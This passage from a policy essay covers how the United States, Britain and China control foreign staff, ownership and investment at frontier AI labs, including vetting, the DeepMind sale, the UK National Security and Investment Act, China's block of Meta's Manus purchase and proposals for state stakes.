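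The comparison may overstate how well vetting works, because a real check might find far fewer than 80 per cent of agents. A trained spy can hide his contacts, and someone whom a foreign service recruits years after he was hired has none to find when he starts the job. If the check found only one agent in five, a ban would remove three more agents than the check. A supporter of exclusion could argue that removing them justifies losing 40 per cent of the lab's staff, if each agent could take something decisive, but he would also have to show that the lab could keep its lead after that loss.

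### Licences, California law and federal help

Some foreign researchers would still need a licence under Khawam and Schnabel's plan because their jobs involve technology that is already controlled. Exceptions cover certain technology for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China, the largest source of leading foreign AI researchers. The lab must apply separately for each researcher and include a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the researcher will pass the technology on. They can approve the application on condition that the lab follows its control plan. Until they decide, the lab must keep the researcher away from the controlled work.

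Arms-export rules are stricter. If a model's answer counts as technical data about weapons, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A lab cannot always predict what a model will answer, so Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping employees who are Chinese citizens out of tests designed to draw out weapons information. These employees could still use models for other work. A firm rule seems reasonable here, because the tests are few and a leak could do great harm.

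Employment law in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, creates another difficulty for vetting. If an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate's background, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to explain the inquiry in writing, get the candidate's written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counter-intelligence assessment to the candidate.

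Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around this. Congress could override the relevant parts of the state's law for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. The government could instead do the counter-intelligence work, keep the evidence, and give the lab only a recommendation on access.

President Trump had opened the way to such help about a week before the Anthropic letter, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but one paragraph gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. That period ended in early October. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, protecting data centres, and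 "assisting with personnel vetting".

This does not guarantee any vetting, because a lab can decline to take part and the agencies can meet the deadline with partnerships that do not include it. Trump did not mention foreign employees in the memorandum or say what standard the agencies should use to judge anyone. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish a clear framework so that labs do not have to guess the rules from letters to individual companies.

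Federal vetting would draw on intelligence that companies lack, such as whether a candidate's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. It would also weaken the protection California's law gives innocent people. A researcher who can read the report on her can point out that it confuses her with someone of the same name. If the lab receives only a recommendation, she may never learn why she lost her access. In the invented company above, about 100 innocent people would be in that position. A security-cleared reviewer who could see the evidence and hear her reply would catch some of these mistakes without showing her the government's sources.

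## How the United States, Britain and China control ownership and staff

Vetting can help a lab decide whom to trust with its secrets, but it does not determine who owns the lab or where its managers work. Britain relies mainly on reviewing company sales. China pressures researchers and founders as well as companies. The United States has used export controls and voluntary agreements. Several of these measures are recent, and there is little evidence so far of their effects.

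### The argument over the DeepMind sale

In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British investor Ian Hogarth asked whether Britain should have blocked Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, and whether it should even buy the company back. He listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, from funding research to nationalising companies, and expected governments to move towards the more forceful ones.

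Hogarth praised Google for paying for DeepMind's computing power and staff. He estimated that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise almost half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018, which he called "a tall order" for a company with no revenue. But he claimed that Britain would have been better off with an independent DeepMind, which can be true even if the sale was best for DeepMind itself. He also hoped the lab would eventually become an international non-profit, so he saw national protection as temporary.

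Nick Clegg was deputy prime minister at the time of the sale, and neither he nor the business secretary, Vince Cable, objected. In April 2026 Clegg told the New Statesman that he had no regrets. He argued that selling to an American company was the founders' quickest route to capital and computing power, and that Britain kept the lab's "intellectual capital" because the headquarters stayed in London. The magazine pointed out that Alphabet, in California, owns the intellectual property. Clegg was Facebook's chief lobbyist from 2018 to 2025 and now sits on the board of a data-centre company, so he is hardly neutral about American technology firms. But he also said that Britain's dependence on American technology was incompatible with "basic sovereignty".

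Clegg's point about capital looks stronger now than it would have in 2014. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training costs at least double every year. At that rate, a hypothetical budget of $10 million in 2016 would have grown to at least $10 billion by 2026. An independent DeepMind would probably have gone to American investors for that much money, and could have ended up largely American-owned anyway. But a lab can raise large sums without selling itself to a larger company, as Anthropic did when it raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026.

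His point about the headquarters looks weaker. By early August 2026 Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, had moved to California within the past year, and control of the Gemini models moved with him. The reasons seem to have been commercial and personal. Hassabis wanted more time for science, and the restructuring followed delayed models and the loss of senior staff (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Even so, a British lab's most important decisions moved to another country without any new sale.

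ThePrint's *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column, suggests how much money Britain may have missed out on. Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind for £400 million, and has since gained roughly $4 trillion in value. If DeepMind accounts for 1 per cent of Alphabet's current value, it is worth about $44 billion, which would put it in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed companies. But the 1 per cent figure is only illustrative, and DeepMind created that value with Google's money, chips and customers. The column recommends making it easier to raise capital in Britain, which would address the founders' reason for selling.

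British ministers probably could not have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, they could generally intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the target had British turnover above £70 million or the merged firm would supply at least a quarter of a market. DeepMind had almost no sales. Even if ministers had blocked the sale, they could not have stopped Google from hiring the researchers one by one.

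### How British law would treat the sale now

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 removed those thresholds. It applies to both British and foreign buyers, whatever the price, according to the law firm Katten's *UK National Security and Investment Act*. This matters for young AI labs, which may hold important technology long before they earn much money. Anyone who wants to buy a company in one of 17 sensitive areas, including certain kinds of AI, may need approval first. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023) says that a deal that must be notified to the government is void if completed without approval.

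A purchase would now go through these steps:

1. The buyer notifies the government, which took an average of 11 working days in 2025–26 to accept a notification as complete.
2. Officials have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in, meaning that they start a full review.
3. A full review can take another 30 working days, and officials can extend it by 45.
4. The government clears the deal or issues a final order, which can set conditions or block the sale. It can also unwind a sale that has already gone through.

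The longest of these paths takes 116 working days, or more than five months, without counting pauses while officials wait for information.

DeepMind as it was in 2014 might have escaped the duty to notify. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021), the regulations that define the sensitive areas, describe AI broadly. It is technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret that data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. But the schedule on AI covers only companies that research or develop AI for at least one of three purposes:

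- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

A lawyer could argue either that a program learning to play Atari identifies objects on a screen or that it merely plays games. The classification would not have mattered much, because the British government can also call in deals outside the 17 areas for review if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security, generally up to five years after completion. A frontier lab whose models find software flaws would almost certainly have to notify the government of a deal.

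The Act does not cover the 2014 sale, because it exempts deals completed before 12 November 2020. It also gave ministers no power over the change of leadership in 2026, since appointing a manager in California is not an acquisition. In a new sale, the government could require the buyer to keep certain work in Britain. According to the Bloomberg column, such promises usually expire or leave room for evasion.

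Recent decisions suggest that the government would let Google buy a British lab, perhaps with conditions. It received 1,324 notifications in 2025–26, called in 60 deals and issued nine final orders, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official report. The origin of the buyer made a large difference:

| Buyers linked to | Share of notified deals | Share of deals called in | Final orders |
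|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 72% | 52% | 5 |
| United States | 28% | 23% | 2 |
| China | Under 5% | 30% | 3 |

The columns add up to more than the total because a deal can involve several countries. On these figures, officials were at least seven times as likely to call in a deal with a Chinese-linked buyer as one with an American-linked buyer. Chinese buyers may have chosen more sensitive targets, so this does not prove bias against them. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* describes the system as one of "cases, not countries", which is supported by the fact that five of the nine final orders involved British-linked buyers.

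Katten notes that eight of the nine orders allowed the deal to go ahead with conditions, such as information-security controls and limits on transferring data or intellectual property. In 2025, for example, the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience had to keep making and supplying the company's products from Britain. A similar condition could require an AI lab to keep supplying the British government. The only deal blocked in 2025–26 was a joint venture between the British company Versarien and a Chinese materials firm.

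The Act has produced few visible results in AI. AI was the fifth most common sector among deals called in during 2024–25, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*, but Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists no AI deal among the following year's final orders. Perhaps few AI deals were dangerous, or the law discouraged risky buyers from trying. Outsiders can't tell, because the government publishes its decision on an individual deal only when it issues a final order.

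Ministers now want to narrow the AI category. Many respondents to a consultation found some definitions, including the one for AI, too broad or too technical. In March 2026 the minister Darren Jones (2026), in *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, promised to redraft the AI schedule to catch fewer low-risk deals. Companies that merely use standard AI tools would no longer have to notify the government. This should not weaken control over frontier labs, which develop their own models, and it would leave officials more time for riskier deals.

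The government's own investments are a weaker way to keep AI companies British. *Who owns the future* (Darling, 2026) reports that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund are American-owned. These companies may still bring Britain jobs and useful products, but public money does not guarantee national ownership unless the government makes it a condition.

Britain restricts foreign researchers far less than it restricts sales, and it has no general ban on their working at AI labs. Its closest equivalent is the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires citizens of many countries to get clearance before doing sensitive research on certain visas. The scheme has covered researchers as well as postgraduate students since 2021, and it mostly affects universities. Citizens of the United States, Japan and the European Union, among others, are exempt,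 so the scheme would not stop an American researcher from joining DeepMind.

### Data centres and access to models

In September 2024 the British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside services such as energy and water. Operators can expect closer support from the government and its security agencies during an attack or a power cut. The designation covers buildings that hold bank and hospital records as well as AI systems. AI itself does not have this status, although people sometimes claim that it does, and neither does a lab such as DeepMind. The designation also has little bearing on models that run in American data centres.

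Separately, planned changes to investment screening would require buyers to notify the government when they acquire a data centre of any size that an outside company runs for its customers, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Even if a government screened every such sale, its own experts might still lack access to the most advanced models.

This seems to have happened to the AI Security Institute in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026) argues in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* that the institute's earlier access to unreleased models had depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspect, of the American government. Nobody has shown publicly that Washington told Anthropic to withhold the model.

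The institute still has access to some frontier models. That December it published its tests of two of OpenAI's strongest models on a hardened network. But the Mythos case shows what Hogarth thought Britain had given up. With a leading lab under its own control, Britain could be sure of testing at least one frontier lab's models. Hogarth later helped to build the institute and became its first chair, and it now depends on foreign owners much as he had warned.

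### China's hold on people and companies

Early in 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Anyone who went was supposed to tell officials their plans beforehand and brief them on returning. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

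The travel advice was not a published law, and it is unclear from the reports how many people it affected. It could prevent some careless conversations and make it harder for American labs to recruit Chinese researchers, but it does not stop anyone from sharing a method online. Researchers who stay at home also miss conversations at foreign conferences that might have improved their work. No public evidence shows whether the secrets the advice protected were worth this loss to China.

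The Chinese government went much further with Manus, a start-up whose Chinese founders built an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. The founders moved the company's headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April, the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it.

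Manus was not a frontier lab, and its agent relied partly on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so China was trying to keep a skilled team and a successful product rather than the weights of a leading model. It may also have wanted to warn other founders that moving to Singapore would not free them from Chinese control. The case shows China's power to keep founders in the country, which British ministers would have lacked in 2014 even if they had been able to block the DeepMind sale.

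After an order to cancel a sale, the buyer still has whatever knowledge it has already gained. Some founders will respond to such an order by staying in China and giving up hope of selling to an American company, while others will start their next company abroad, before there is anything in China for officials to claim. If many go abroad, China will lose more start-ups than it kept by cancelling the sale.

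The Chinese state also has influence as a shareholder. State-linked investors hold stakes of about 1 per cent in units of several internet companies, an arrangement that Hogarth referred to in 2018 as "special management shares". At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the stake came with a seat on the board of its main Chinese subsidiary. A board seat can give the state more influence than a much larger stake without one.

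China has been more relaxed about letting companies publish their models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict later models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Foreign users would then lose access to improvements but could keep running the models they had already downloaded.

### The American rule on weights and what followed

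In January 2025, five days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a framework that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A lab with 32,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about three months to do that many.

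The framework sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, got preferential treatment, while countries under an American arms embargo faced an almost complete ban. The rest, including Poland and Switzerland, faced caps on the computing power they could import. Some American allies in this group objected strongly. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR. The main obligations had not yet taken effect, so nobody knows whether they would have improved security.

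Companies and allies could read the Biden rule in advance, which was an advantage over the June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models. Its fixed threshold was a weakness because training methods improve quickly. A lab in 2027 might match a 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only an eighth as many. The newer model would be just as useful to a thief but would fall outside the rule. A government could lower the threshold each year, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary models.

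The Trump administration has since relied partly on agreements with the labs. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. An auditor might well find weak security that managers had ignored. But the accord is voluntary, so the government can't take a company to court for breaking it.

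Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. The choice suggests the White House sees AI at least partly as a security matter. But neither the accord nor Clayton's appointment changed who may own a lab or work in one. Informal pressure may matter more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted the government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

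In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. The companies had been renting chips that American rules prevented them from importing. The rule will not make model weights harder to steal, but if it works, stolen weights will be less useful to anyone who lacks enough chips at home.

American officials can also block foreign purchases of companies on security grounds. In 2018 Trump stopped a $117 billion takeover of the chipmaker Qualcomm. Yet state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have bought minority stakes in leading American AI labs. Treating minority stakes differently from takeovers can be reasonable, because a small shareholder need not see a lab's secrets. Still, the government has accepted foreign investment in the labs more readily than the campaigners against foreign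 staff accept foreign engineers.

### A public stake or a state-run project

Several American politicians and executives proposed in 2026 that the government should own a stake in the leading AI companies, of between 5 and 50 per cent. Supporters want the public to share in the profits, particularly if AI replaces many workers. A 5 per cent stake in a lab worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $380 for each American household. Households would receive this money only once, and only if the government sold the shares.

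A stake could also improve security if it came with the right powers. With a board seat, the government could learn about security failures early, and with a veto it could block a sale to a foreign buyer. But it could get the same information and veto by law, without buying shares. A stake also creates a conflict of interest, because the government loses money when it delays the lab's products for safety reasons, and it may be tempted to favour that lab over a safer competitor.

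A state-run project would go much further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. One argument for such a project is that a secret is less likely to leak if fewer organisations hold it. Suppose four private labs know the same method, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of losing it to a spy. The chance that at least one loses it is 59 per cent. A single project with the same defences would have a 20 per cent chance, and a government might defend it better. A single project could also slow down for safety tests without falling behind a domestic competitor.

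The numbers are invented, and the advantage would shrink if spies concentrated on the one remaining target. It would disappear if they raised that target's chance of losing the method to 59 per cent. A single theft could also take the country's most advanced work, because it would all be in one place. A project that required security clearances would probably turn away many of the foreign researchers American labs depend on.

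Competition among AI labs also benefits national security. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Under a state monopoly, the Pentagon would have no alternative if the state's project chose a poor method or had a serious accident. A monopoly would also give whoever ran the government control of the most capable models, which should worry even people who trust the present government.

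A rival might also try to stop such a project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would invite China to sabotage it. It is uncertain whether China would take that risk, but a large government programme with an openly military purpose would look more like a threat than several companies selling software. Guarding today's products is therefore a weak reason for a state-run project. The case is strongest if private labs prove unable to protect a model that could decide a war.

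### Security gained and allies pushed away

None of the three governments has published good evidence that its controls prevented the theft of a frontier lab's secrets. The controls may still have done so, because abandoned spying attempts leave little trace. Other effects of the controls are visible to outsiders. China stopped a sale, Britain attached conditions to several, and the United States briefly cut off its allies' access to two models.

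The American action did the most to encourage allies to look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Macron said publicly that Europe's governments could not depend on models that might disappear overnight. They explain the reaction with a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who use the term "chokepoint effect" for cases where a state at the centre of a network cuts others off. Each use of this power gives everyone else more reason to find another supplier. Farrell and Newman's original examples were financial messaging and the internet, but a few American labs now hold a similar position in AI.

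So far there is more evidence of warnings and plans than of new frontier labs. Building one is so expensive that many allies may complain but keep buying from America. An ally that expects a two-week interruption every few years can keep a weaker model in reserve, but one that fears losing access during a war has a much better reason to spend billions on its own lab. Chinese open-weight models are cheaper, but an ally that relied on future versions would depend on China's decisions instead.

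Controls seem most likely to drive allies away when they cut off something allies already use, without warning or published rules. British investment screening has none of these features, since it affects people who want to buy a company, not its existing customers. China's treatment of Manus mostly threatens founders and investors, so its main risk is that start-ups will leave. The United States could reduce its risk of driving allies away by publishing its criteria and promising them notice, but it would then be less free to act quickly in an emergency.

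The table compares the three countries on each step of the ladder of treatments, as of early December 2026.

| Treatment | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security advice | Voluntary model tests, the September accord and an offer of help with vetting | AI Security Institute tests models when labs agree | Officials advise leading researchers against travel to America |
| Mandatory security standards | No federal standard for protecting weights | None specific to frontier labs; data centres have critical status | Rules for public AI services, focused largely on content |
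| Limits on foreign staff and users | 2025 weights rule dropped; June 2026 order withdrawn; remote use of chips restricted | Clearance for some foreign researchers, mainly at universities | Reported exit bans on two Manus founders; open-weight releases continue |
| Investment screening | Can block foreign purchases, but has allowed Gulf funds to hold minority stakes | Can block, unwind or set conditions on sales, but not the 2014 DeepMind sale | Prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus |
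| State stake | Proposed for AI labs | Public fund backs AI companies, many of them American-owned | Small stakes in some internet companies, at least one with a board seat |
| State ownership | Proposed, not adopted | Hogarth suggested buying DeepMind back; no government has tried | Leading labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI remain private companies |
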